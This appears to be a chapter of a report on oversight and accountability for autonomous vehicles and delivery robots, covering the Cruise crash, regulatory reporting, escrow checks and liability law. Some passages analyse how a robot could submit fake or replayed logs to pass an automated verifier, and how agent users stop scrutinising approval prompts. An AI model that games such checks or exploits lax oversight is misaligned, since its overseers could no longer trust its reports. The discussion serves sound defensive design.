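People who want a human to make the decisions argue that some choices require an understanding of context and of what is at stake, which machines may lack. Human Rights Watch made this case against fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), and added that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what they did. The Teamsters, an American union that represents lorry drivers, backed California bills that would have required a trained person in every heavy self-driving lorry. The governor vetoed the bills in 2023 and 2024, and the state's 2026 rules allow these lorries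 to run with nobody on board. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but a person in the cab can also put out warning triangles or deal with a burst tyre, which a remote assistant can't.

Critics reply that people often cannot do what such rules expect. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that the evidence did not support their reliance on human overseers, and that the policies could make faulty systems look acceptable while shifting responsibility to front-line staff. He would require agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they use the system. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report a related problem with software agents, whose users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving actions without scrutiny. They favour requiring approval only for risky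 or irreversible actions and relaxing that requirement as an agent proves reliable.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the person adds something the machine lacks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI outperformed people. These results favour asking a human assistant what a police officer's gesture means and leaving emergency braking to the automated monitor. They also imply that a good division of work may become a bad one as the software improves.

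The evidence seems to favour the critics on fast decisions and the supporters on slow, unusual ones, where the person named on the approval is more likely to have actually judged the decision.

An operator can measure how often its own assistants reject dangerous proposals by mixing simulated requests, some containing such proposals, in with the real ones. If the assistants reject 190 of 200 dangerous proposals, their approval is a useful safeguard. If they reject only 40, the operator should not count their approval as a safety measure or blame the next assistant who misses one.

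## Confirming the outcome and reporting what went wrong

A runtime monitor or a remote assistant can approve an action that still goes wrong, because the pavement was icy or the road was not as clear as it looked. An outcome check compares the action's predicted result with its actual result. If they differ, the machine should not move again until a person or an automated system has explained why.

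### Comparing the expected state with the observed one

Suppose the delivery robot commands its wheels to move it 30 centimetres before the next decision. The wheel sensors report 30 centimetres, but the lidar, measuring against a garden wall, reports 12. Either the wheels are slipping or the robot is pushing against something, which could be a person. The check can be a single inequality, where x is the distance travelled and T is a tolerance:

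|x_observed − x_predicted| > T

If the ordinary difference between the two figures is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, a tolerance T of 9 centimetres will stop a robot that has no fault about once in 370 checks, or eight times per delivery. Requiring three disagreements in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if the errors are independent, but the robot could travel another 60 centimetres before the third. It makes sense to require three in ordinary driving and to stop the robot at the first disagreement after any contact.

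The check that confirms an outcome should use a sensor that the decision did not depend on. If a delivery robot's map has the numbers of two houses swapped, the robot will drive to the wrong door, compare its position with the same map and record the delivery as correct. A photograph of the number on the door would expose the mistake.

If the robot has just touched someone and hasn't located them, almost any movement could make things worse. Staying still also has risks, so the robot has a separate fallback for road crossings.

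### Who does the checking

| Who checks | Example | What the checker shares with the decision | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | A scale in the compartment shows that the parcel has gone | The computer, and often the map | Errors in whatever they share |
| Another machine | A second robot passes the door, or the building's own camera films the delivery | The same software and map in the first case, almost nothing in the second | Anything that happened out of its view |
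| An employee | A remote assistant looks at the doorstep photograph | The robot's cameras, and an employer who wants a success | Anything outside the picture |
| The customer | The customer confirms that the parcel arrived | Nothing | Harm to anyone else |

Suppose ten deliveries in a thousand go to the wrong door, six of them because of map errors. A second robot with the same map would miss all six, but customers would probably report most of them by the evening. However, a customer might falsely deny receiving a parcel, since doing so may get them a refund. The operator has an incentive to claim that the parcel arrived, so neither should be the only checker.

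### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A crash in San Francisco shows what can happen when a car moves again without a proper outcome check. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. Cruise (2024) later published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's behaviour, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the two investigations' timelines and drew safety lessons that both had left out of scope.

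At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the road ahead against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking and threw her into the next lane. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at 18.6 miles per hour. The Nissan's driver fled.

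Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the woman only by commanding the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It commanded them 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people need more than a second to react. Koopman objects that the car had much earlier warnings. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that one might hit the other. Braking the instant she landed would be difficult even for a computer, but braking when the Nissan hit her would have been much easier, since the car could stop from that speed in about 1.2 seconds.

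The car's behaviour after the impact is harder to defend. Its software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over after a side impact. To locate the impact, it used the tracked position of the object just before contact. The woman was so close to the car that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. This made the tracked position wrong, so the software classed the frontal collision as a side impact.

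The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman. It was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but an error in the map's lane edge made the software reject that spot. At 1.83 seconds the car started moving again with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and came to rest at 8.8 seconds, though it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

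Several signals could have contradicted the software's conclusion:

| Seconds from impact | Signal | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | A camera recorded the Nissan hitting a pedestrian whom the car was tracking | An injured person was close by |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | The software repeatedly lost track of her | She was still near, but the car no longer knew where |
| −0.25 | The car braked because something occupied the space in front of it | Any impact would be frontal |
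| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her and triggered the anti-lock brakes | Something was under the car |
| 0 to 8.8 | The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs | A person was under the car |
| 3.8 | A wheel slipped and the traction control reacted | Something was holding the car back |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others | Something was still obstructing the car |

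The first five signals were available before the car moved off. Some of them prove little alone; a pothole, for example, can also trigger anti-lock brakes. But the software had braked for an object straight ahead and, a quarter of a second later, recorded a collision from the side. A check comparing these findings would have had more than a second and a half to keep the car from moving off. The software also briefly detected the woman's legs after the impact but did not identify or track them.

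Only the last signal stopped the car, and the software treated it as a fault in the car's ability to drive. The signal still worked as a kind of outcome check, using wheel sensors instead of the lidar track that had misled the software. It came four seconds too late, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a self-test before the pull-over would probably have found nothing wrong.

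### Would human confirmation have helped?

Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least a remote assistant's permission to move again. Assistants in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one assistant saw the woman land on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify these accounts because one assistant declined an interview and the other did not respond.

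If the notes are accurate, an assistant with the power to refuse would very likely have kept the car still. This is not certain, because Cruise's response team first rated the crash as minor, apparently on information from remote assistance. People can also give the wrong answer, as the agent in Austin did in clearing a Waymo car to pass a school bus. The answer would have depended heavily on the question. An assistant asked "OK to pull over?" could easily give a quick yes, but one asked "Where is the pedestrian?" would have to look for her, and one of the cameras showed her legs.

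A hold of this kind would block a lane for perhaps half a minute, or several minutes if every assistant was busy. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman can imagine how that pressure might have led to a design that moved the car so soon. But finding out whether someone is under the car is worth a short traffic jam. The delivery robot could have a similar rule that keeps its brakes on after any contact until a person has located everyone the robot was tracking in the ten seconds before.

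### What Cruise knew and what it disclosed

Within hours, Cruise had evidence that its car had dragged the woman. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, and saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. The car's full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but staff received no notice until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. By then, an engineer had worked out from remote assistance data that the car had probably dragged the woman, and had said so at 3:45 in a chat channel with 77 members. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators that morning.

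Early news reports blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Executives were determined to correct this, and kept giving reporters a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" well after they knew it was false.

Each audience saw something different:

| Audience | First account, 2–3 October | Full video |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A 21-second video that left out the dragging | Cruise decided not to show it |
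| The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator | A video that kept freezing and, by some accounts, never resumed after a pause at the impact | 3 October, after the meeting |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: most Cruise staff present recall the full video, but the DMV says it ended at the first stop | 13 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, played several times | Seen at the meeting |
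| The California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video | 19 October |

Cruise staff planned to play the video and wait for questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", and the team prepared an answer about it but didn't give it because nobody asked. During the meeting, someone remarked that moving a car with a person underneath was the last thing anyone should do, and Cruise's staff did not say that their car had done this.

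The city officials saw the whole video clearly, noticed the second movement and asked about it. This suggests that the recording was good enough evidence for people who could see it. But Cruise controlled the file, the connection and the camera angles. When the DMV later asked for nine camera views, Cruise first showed it a six-view video that left out the lower front cameras, which best showed the impact and the pull-over.

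The written reports had the same gap. On its form, NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's first report, on 3 October, ended with the impact. The paralegal who drafted it did not know about the dragging. Before the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates on the accident or the woman's condition. One replied that there was no news, referring only to the woman's condition, and the ten-day report repeated the first. Cruise included the dragging only in the 30-day report, after General Motors had pressed for it.

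Cruise's engineers had also asked on 3 October whether to take the whole fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Other cars with the same flaw therefore stayed in service for another three weeks.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It argued that Cruise would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video on the same day it was trying to hide the footage from the DMV. However, Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. It heard that an employee had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV failed to notice the dragging. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

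The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then halted driverless service everywhere and recalled the software in 950 cars. The chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In 2024 Cruise agreed to settlements of $112,500 with the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million with NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient view. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

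### Who selects the evidence

Investigators should receive the record of an outcome without the party under investigation choosing what goes into it. The machine can automatically send the same recording, from every camera, to its operator and to an outside party such as the escrow agent. This would have helped whether Cruise's staff were dishonest or just had a bad internet connection.

After an impact, the delivery robot should keep saving data until a person releases it, rather than stop at a fixed time. The car's first clip covered three seconds and its second covered fourteen, but neither showed the dragging. The correction to the UN rules proposed in April 2026 would require images until seven seconds after the trigger, when the woman was still under the moving car. The robot's buffer saves ten seconds after the trigger, which would have included the car's final stop with about a second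 to spare. Ten more minutes of full data would take up about 4.4 GB, as much as an ordinary day's 20 clips.

The company should still explain the recording, because an outsider may not know what a "minimal risk condition" is or why the car attempted one. It can submit the explanation with the evidence. Whoever signs the report should have watched the whole recording, and Quinn Emanuel recommends that a senior engineer or safety officer and a regulatory lawyer approve each report. The investigator needs the whole recording even when there is a good reason to limit who else sees it, such as the wish of Cruise's chief executive to spare viewers the sight of the woman's injuries.

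### The federal crash-reporting order

The duty to report the Cruise crash came from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021. A third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. The order applies to the manufacturers, developers and operators it names if the automated system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash.

| | Automated driving | Driver assistance, with a human driver |
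|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Report | Report |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report | No report |
| Property damage alone | Report above a threshold of $1,000 | No report |

Companies must now report the most severe crashes within five days of learning of them, and the others monthly. They have to update a report only when they receive new information. Cruise had one day to report, and had to file an update after ten days even if nothing had changed. The longer deadline could improve first reports by giving the staff who brief the regulator time to watch the video. But Cruise left out something its engineers already knew, and a rule about new information might not prompt a company to correct an old mistake. The fixed update date did not work well either, because Cruise repeated the error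 in its ten-day report.

The order has several other gaps:

- A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the narrative. These are the fields an outside investigator would most want to read.
- A company must pass on new information that it receives, but has no duty to go and look for it.
- Companies do not have to report their mileage or fleet size. One with 40 crashes in 10 million miles looks worse than one with 20 crashes in 2 million, although its crash rate is less than half as high.
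- The order covers crashes, so a near miss or a serious traffic violation does not count.

It also covers only motor vehicles, so a city that licenses pavement robots would have to put a similar duty in the permit.

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised the amendment for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that underreport crashes. The programme looks likely to continue, since NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* seeks approval for three more years, with modifications.

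The reports can still reveal what a company might not announce. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, found four new filings from Tesla, including one that classed a crash as a remote operator collision. Anyone who read that entry would know to ask for the operator's screen recording.

### School buses and Waymo's software fix

The January 2026 incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin is mixed evidence on whether practice has improved. The investigators' preliminary report included the question the car sent and the agent's answer, so they had an important part of the record early on. After the Cruise crash, by contrast, there is no sign that the company spoke to its own remote assistants until more than a week later.

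But the car hit nothing, so the federal order did not require a report. The school district had found earlier violations through cameras on its own buses, so it was the kind of independent checker that Cruise lacked. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children, until the problem was fixed. Waymo did not agree, so the cars kept driving while the outcome was in dispute.

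*Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that violations continued after Waymo's recall and that federal regulators were investigating in November 2026 whether the software fix had worked. The investigation covers nearly 2,900 robotaxis. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes work on new federal safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, which may eventually address such cases directly.

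Waymo could test its fix by comparing its own count of illegal passes with the count from the district's cameras. If the cameras record five in a month and Waymo's logs record two, the cars probably failed to recognise the bus or its signals in the other three. Waymo's engineers could not find those three from the logs alone.

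## Settling payment and compensation

The customer owes the operator a fee if the delivery robot's parcel arrives, and someone may owe compensation if the robot injures a person or damages property on the way. For example, the robot might knock a woman over at 2:10 and deliver its parcel correctly at 2:20. The customer's confirmation would show that the fee is due, but it would be irrelevant to the woman's claim.

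| | Payment for the work | Compensation for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who is owed | The operator | The injured person |
| Evidence that closes the account | Proof that the parcel reached the right door, and a day without a complaint | Proof that the robot caused the injury, medical evidence, and an agreement or judgment on the sum |
| When settlement should wait | The photograph, the map and the customer disagree | The injury may get worse, or the injured person has not seen the recording |
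| What should not delay it | An unrelated injury claim | A dispute among the companies over who pays in the end |

The operator should keep payment and compensation in separate files. Otherwise, a clerk could refund a £5 fee, mark the trip "resolved" and close the only file that records an injury.

### Escrow and proof of completion

A customer who pays first may never get the parcel, and an operator that delivers first may never get the money. With escrow, a third party holds the payment until someone proves that the work is done. Groshev and Castelló Ferrer (2026), in *RODEO*, automated this for a robot that collected rubbish in a university lab. The money was held by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out according to fixed rules. Each cleaning task had five steps:

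1. The lab created a task and locked 100 tokens in the smart contract.
2. The robot picked up the item, showed it to the camera of a smart bin and dropped it in. The bin sent the robot a message confirming this.
3. The robot submitted its log, which included the bin's message.
4. A verification program replayed the log in a simulator at three times normal speed. It checked that the robot had stopped in the right places, moved its arm, opened its gripper at the bin and received the message.
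5. The contract paid the robot if the log passed, or refunded the lab if it failed.

The researchers report 59 completed tasks over three days, of which 51 were cleaning tasks and 8 were battery charges. The robot paid the lab 200 tokens for each charge. A cleaning task took a median of 3.2 minutes, and checking it took about 1.1 minutes. The experiment did not test whether the system could withstand someone with a reason to cheat, because the tokens had no value outside it.

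The published accounts also don't balance. After 51 rewards and 8 charges, the robot should have gained 3,500 tokens, but the paper reports that the robot's balance rose from 2,000 to 4,100, a gain of 2,100. The paper does not explain the missing 1,400 tokens, which equal 14 rewards.

Groshev and Castelló Ferrer acknowledge that a robot could submit fake messages or replay old data. The simulator tests whether the recorded movements would complete the task, so a recording of yesterday's trip might pass as today's. The bin's message is better evidence because the bin is separate from the robot, but the message reached the verification program inside the robot's own log. It would be safer for the bin to sign a message containing the task number and time, and send it directly to the verification program. Groshev and Castelló Ferrer instead suggest signing hardware or a sealed log for the robot,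 which would expose later changes but not a false reading.

### Getting facts about the world into a contract

A smart contract can check a signature or a balance exactly, but it needs an outside source, called an oracle, to report whether a parcel is on a doorstep. In RODEO the oracle ran on a local server in the lab, so the party that owed the payment also controlled the program that determined whether it was due.

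Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that a smart contract can be the agreement, the escrow agent and the court at once. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to perform a computation, and the worker can submit a cryptographic proof of completion. There is no equivalent proof that a robot left a parcel at the right address. The robot can sign its position and photograph, but both may be wrong.

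The operator could send a code to the customer's phone and have the robot open its lid only when someone enters it. This would be good evidence that the parcel reached the right person, but the customer would have to be at home. For a parcel left on the doorstep, the contract might require two of three signals to agree: the robot's position, the door number in the photograph, and the customer's confirmation. If no two agree, the money should stay in escrow until a person reviews the evidence.

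### When cheating does not pay

No check catches every false claim, but a deposit can make cheating unprofitable anyway. Suppose the operator earns a fee F for each delivery and could save an amount c by leaving the parcel on the nearest street corner and claiming to have delivered it. The operator also lodges a deposit D. If the checker detects the cheating, which happens with probability p, the operator loses both the fee and the deposit. Let k be the cost of an honest delivery. The expected profits are:

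Honest: F − k

Cheating: (1 − p)F − pD − (k − c)

Honesty pays at least as well when the first is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

p(F + D) ≥ c

If the fee is £5, cheating saves £4 and the checker catches half of all false claims, then 0.5 × (5 + D) must be at least 4, so the deposit must be at least £3. The deposit rises steeply as detection gets worse:

| Probability of detection | Smallest deposit |
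|---|---|
| 80% | £0 |
| 50% | £3 |
| 25% | £11 |
| 10% | £35 |

The condition assumes that the checker never fails an honest delivery. If the checker fails honest deliveries with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f)(F + D) ≥ c. With a 10% error rate, the deposit in the example rises from £3 to £5, and an honest operator loses an average of £1 per delivery, a fifth of its fee. The operator would therefore need a way to appeal.

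A larger deposit can partly replace checking. Suppose an employee paid £15 an hour takes one minute to review a doorstep photograph and catches 80% of false claims. Reviewing every delivery costs 25p per delivery and requires no deposit. Reviewing a random quarter costs about 6p per delivery, but detection falls to 20% and a £15 deposit is required. The operator must not be able to predict which deliveries the employee will review.

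### Two draft standards for agent payments

Two proposals from September 2026, *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) and *VCAP* (Stone, 2026), would standardise such arrangements for software agents that hire one another. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops internet standards. Neither is an IETF standard, and both expire in March 2027.

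Sharma uses the same condition, and credits it to earlier work on deterrence going back to Jeremy Bentham. The new term is E, the part of the fee that the worker receives before the check. The service that holds the money does not know how much the worker could save by cheating, so Sharma assumes it could be as much as the whole fee. The required deposit is then:

D ≥ F(1 − p)/p + E

For the £5 delivery with 50% detection, this gives a deposit of £5 instead of £3, or £7.50 if the customer pays half the fee in advance. Sharma also shows that a deposit of 10% of the price, which the draft calls the conventional figure, deters cheating only if the checker catches about 91% of it.

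A person who discovers the cheating might also accept a bribe. With a £3 deposit, the operator in the example would lose £8 if reported, so if the reward for reporting is £2, any bribe between £2 and £8 leaves both sides better off. Sharma proposes letting the customer report the cheating too, and paying the full reward to each person who independently discovers it. The operator would then have to spend more on bribes to keep everyone quiet, but according to the draft, bribery could still work when only one person discovers the cheating.

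Stone describes no deposit from the worker. In the delivery example, the threat of losing the fee would deter cheating only if the checker caught at least 80% of it. The draft handles delays well. If the checker has not replied within a set time, normally 30 minutes, the money stays in escrow until a person decides. The draft also warns of a conflict of interest when a marketplace runs its own checker, but it includes an optional setting that skips the automated check and accepts the worker's word. An auditor should find out how often anyone uses this setting and who allowed it.

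Neither proposal is designed for injuries. Sharma caps what the worker can owe under the contract and leaves any further loss to other remedies. In the draft's example, the cap equals the price. A similar cap on the robot's delivery contract would be £5, which is too little to compensate someone for a broken ankle.

### Blockchain or a trusted checker

The main advantage of a smart contract is that the parties don't have to trust whoever holds the money. Sharma admits that the service holding the funds could keep them, and that the draft's signed records would only make the theft traceable. But a smart contract pays according to the checker's verdict, so the parties still have to trust the checker. An operator that makes 10,000 deliveries a day at £5 each, and waits a day for complaints, has about £50,000 in escrow at any time, which a bank or a regulated payment company can hold.

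Xu gives two other reasons for using a blockchain. Software agents have no legal identity, so they cannot open bank accounts, and card fees of around 30 cents make very small payments uneconomic. Neither matters much for deliveries, because the operator is a company with a bank account and can bill regular customers monthly. Xu also wants agents to operate without a human or company behind them. This would be a serious drawback for a machine that can injure people, because the victim would have nobody to sue.

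Groshev and Castelló Ferrer list fluctuating fees, slow confirmations and added complexity among the drawbacks of using a blockchain. One compromise is to use it only for short proofs. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes an identity system for agents that keeps compact commitments on the blockchain and everything else on ordinary servers.

For most delivery fleets, an ordinary contract that names an independent checker and a procedure for appeals is probably better than a smart contract. If the checker makes a mistake, the operator can return the money the next day, whereas a smart contract can reverse a payment only if its programmers allowed for it. A blockchain might be worthwhile if robots from many companies in different countries paid to use one another's charging points and the companies could not agree on who should hold the money.

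### Britain's insurer-first rule

Victims should not have to wait for compensation until the companies agree on what went wrong. Under the UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer pays first. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, the insurer is liable for the resulting injuries and most damage to other people's property. The victim has to show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. If the victim was partly to blame, the compensation is reduced in the usual way.

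Once a judgment, arbitration award or enforceable agreement fixes the sum, the insurer has two years to start a claim against anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer of a defective brake. If it recovers more than it paid, it must give the victim the difference.

Insurers will need data from the vehicle to settle claims. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), notes that insurers now rely heavily on what drivers tell them, but passengers in a self-driving car may not be watching the road, and some cars will be empty. The Law Commissions had recommended recording at least the date, time and location whenever the self-driving feature switches on or off, issues a demand for a person to take over, or detects a collision. These records would help show that the insurer-first rule applies, but not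 whether the brakes were defective.

The rule covers only vehicles on an official list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), which was still empty in May 2026. According to Shoosmiths' *Automated vehicles government launches self driving pilot scheme*, vehicles in the new taxi and bus pilot must be registered under the 2018 Act, which would bring them under the rule.

The legal position of delivery robots is less certain. Hendy (2025), a transport minister, wrote in *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots* that they are likely to count as motor vehicles if intended for use on roads, which legally include pavements, but that no court has tested this. Living Streets' *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* reports that they already operate in cities including Leeds, Cambridge and Bristol. Another minister, Lightwood (2026), said in *Delivery Services*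 in May that the government had approved none of these operations and would create a new category for such vehicles when parliamentary time allowed. Until a robot is on the list, anyone it injures has to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, including software, whether or not they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The old directive still covers a robot that reached the market before then, even if the robot injures someone in 2028.

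The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the defendant's computers. The directive therefore requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds if the claimant requests it, has gone to court and has shown that the claim is plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with logs that only the manufacturer can decode.

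The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. In especially complex cases, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that each is likely but excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

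The disclosure rule could have made a difference in a case like *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the judge found negligence but no wilful withholding, because the directive's presumption does not depend on intent. European courts will still have to decide whether the presumption applies when a company produces the data late or deleted it before anyone sued. A company that had deleted the data could argue that it no longer had any evidence to disclose.

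### One broken ankle under both systems

In the earlier example, a robot slides on frost at 1°C, below its 3°C limit, and breaks a woman's ankle. This time the accident also smashes the parcel inside the robot. In both places, the customer gets the £5 fee back the same day because the delivery failed, and can claim for the parcel under the delivery contract.

Assume the robot in Leeds is on the official list. The woman shows that it was driving itself when it hit her, and the insurer agrees to pay £12,000. She does not have to find out about the frost. The 2018 Act does not cover the parcel, because it excludes goods that the vehicle carries for payment.

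The insurer then examines the trace. If the brakes were weaker than the manufacturer had promised, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If the operator ignored the temperature limit, the insurer will probably bear the cost and raise the premium next year, because the operator is its customer. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to look for a defect, and the operator has a reason to hide the temperature reading.

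In the Rotterdam case, we assume the robot reached the market in 2027. The woman sues the manufacturer and supports her claim with a medical report and a witness who saw the robot slide. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose its braking tests and any trace it holds. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes a defect. Otherwise, the manufacturer may argue that the robot was safe above 3°C and that the operator misused it. The woman can reply that such misuse was foreseeable, and that a robot with a thermometer should have stayed in the depot.

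If the court finds a defect, the manufacturer must compensate the claimant in full, even though the operator was also careless. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the money from the operator under national law. If the court finds no defect, the claimant gets nothing under the directive and has to sue the operator for negligence. Bringing both claims at the start would be sensible, especially since the operator may be the only one with the trace.

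The British rule is quicker for the victim, but she can be paid without anyone explaining the accident. The EU rules give her a way to obtain the evidence, but only if she goes to court.

### Settling before anyone knows the cause

Most injury claims end in a settlement, and the parties often agree to keep it confidential. An early payment can give an injured person what they need, but it also ends the involvement of the person with the strongest reason to ask what happened. UnHerd reports that a Starship delivery robot injured a woman in Arizona, and that when she contacted the company, a representative offered her takeaway discount codes along with the company's insurance details.

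Settling can also be cheaper than repairing the fault. If a braking defect injures six people a year and each accepts £12,000, settlements cost the operator £72,000 a year. They would take more than two years to exceed the cost of a £200,000 repair, so the operator might keep paying them instead. If every settlement is confidential, later victims will not know about earlier ones. The EU directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, but not settlements.

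The operator can pay medical bills and lost wages at once without asking the victim to give up the rest of the claim. A final settlement can keep the amount private and still protect the evidence, if the city's permit or the insurer's policy requires terms such as these:

- The victim receives a copy of the recording before signing.
- Both sides remain free to give the facts and the evidence to regulators and investigators.
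- Nobody has to delete or hand back evidence.
- The licensing office receives notice of the settlement, and the case stays open until a named engineer has reported the cause.

The operator also has to keep the record long enough to cover claims between companies. If the woman in Leeds sues just before her three years run out and the case takes a year to settle, the insurer can still sue the manufacturer almost six years after the accident. An operator that deleted the trace after three years would have destroyed the best evidence of whether the brakes were defective.

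An investigation that does not depend on a claim offers the best protection. Uber settled with the family of the woman killed in Tempe within two weeks, but the National Transportation Safety Board still investigated and published the causes the following year. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for similar inspectors in Great Britain, whose main purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the government asked for views on incident investigations but had published no response by late July. The inspectors' remit covers authorised vehicles on roads, so a city that wants similar investigations for pavement robots would have to require them in the permit.

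## Controlling what the system learns and how its software changes

After a robot slides on frost and breaks a woman's ankle, the manufacturer will probably want to improve its braking software. Learning from accidents makes robots safer, but if the manufacturer installs the new version on every robot and keeps no copy of the old one, part of the evidence is lost, because nobody can run the software that was driving when the robot hit her. The manufacturer therefore has to control what goes into each new version and know which version was running on each trip.

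### Four ways experience changes a machine

Some robots adapt on board. A delivery robot might measure how quickly it slows on each surface and adjust its estimate of its braking. After a month, two robots that left the factory with identical software would behave differently. If one of them returns to work after a collision, it may overwrite the estimate it was using when it collided. The notes that a general-purpose model keeps cause the same problem.

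Retraining on fleet data changes every robot in the fleet. The manufacturer collects recordings, people or programs label the objects in them, and engineers train a new neural network on the labelled recordings. If the labellers marked scooters as bins in 400 clips, the mistake ends up in the network's weights, where nobody can read it. Training again on the same clips won't normally produce the same network, because the outcome also depends on random starting values and the order of the clips. The manufacturer therefore has to keep the weights as well as the training data and procedure.

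A new map or threshold is a much smaller change and easier to miss. Suppose the robot slows for any object with at least a 25% chance of being a child, and the manufacturer raises this threshold to 40% to reduce false alarms. The robot will no longer slow for an object with a 30% chance of being a child, as it would have before the change. If the software's version number is still 4.2, an investigator may unknowingly replay the recording with the wrong threshold.

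A full software update can change perception, planning and control together, so it is hard to tell which change altered the robot's behaviour. The update can also invalidate an assumption in a safety proof, for example by lengthening the interval between the runtime monitor's checks.

To address all four cases, the manufacturer can compute a single hash of the program, weights, map, thresholds and on-board memory together, and the robot can log it in every trip record, and again whenever any of these changes.

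### From an incident to a new version

| Step | Who approves it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | Operator's claims manager | A complete copy of the robot's software, settings and memory, with its hash and the time |
| Trace the data | Manufacturer's head of perception | A list of the recordings behind each model, with their labels and sources |
| State the permitted change | Manufacturer's safety engineer | A dated statement of what may change, what may not, and the pass marks |
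| Test against past incidents | Manufacturer's safety engineer | Results for the old and new versions on the same cases, including failures |
| Release to a few robots | Manufacturer's release manager | Which robot ran which version on each trip, and the conditions for stopping |
| Keep a way back | Manufacturer's release manager | The previous version, and the date and result of the last rehearsal |

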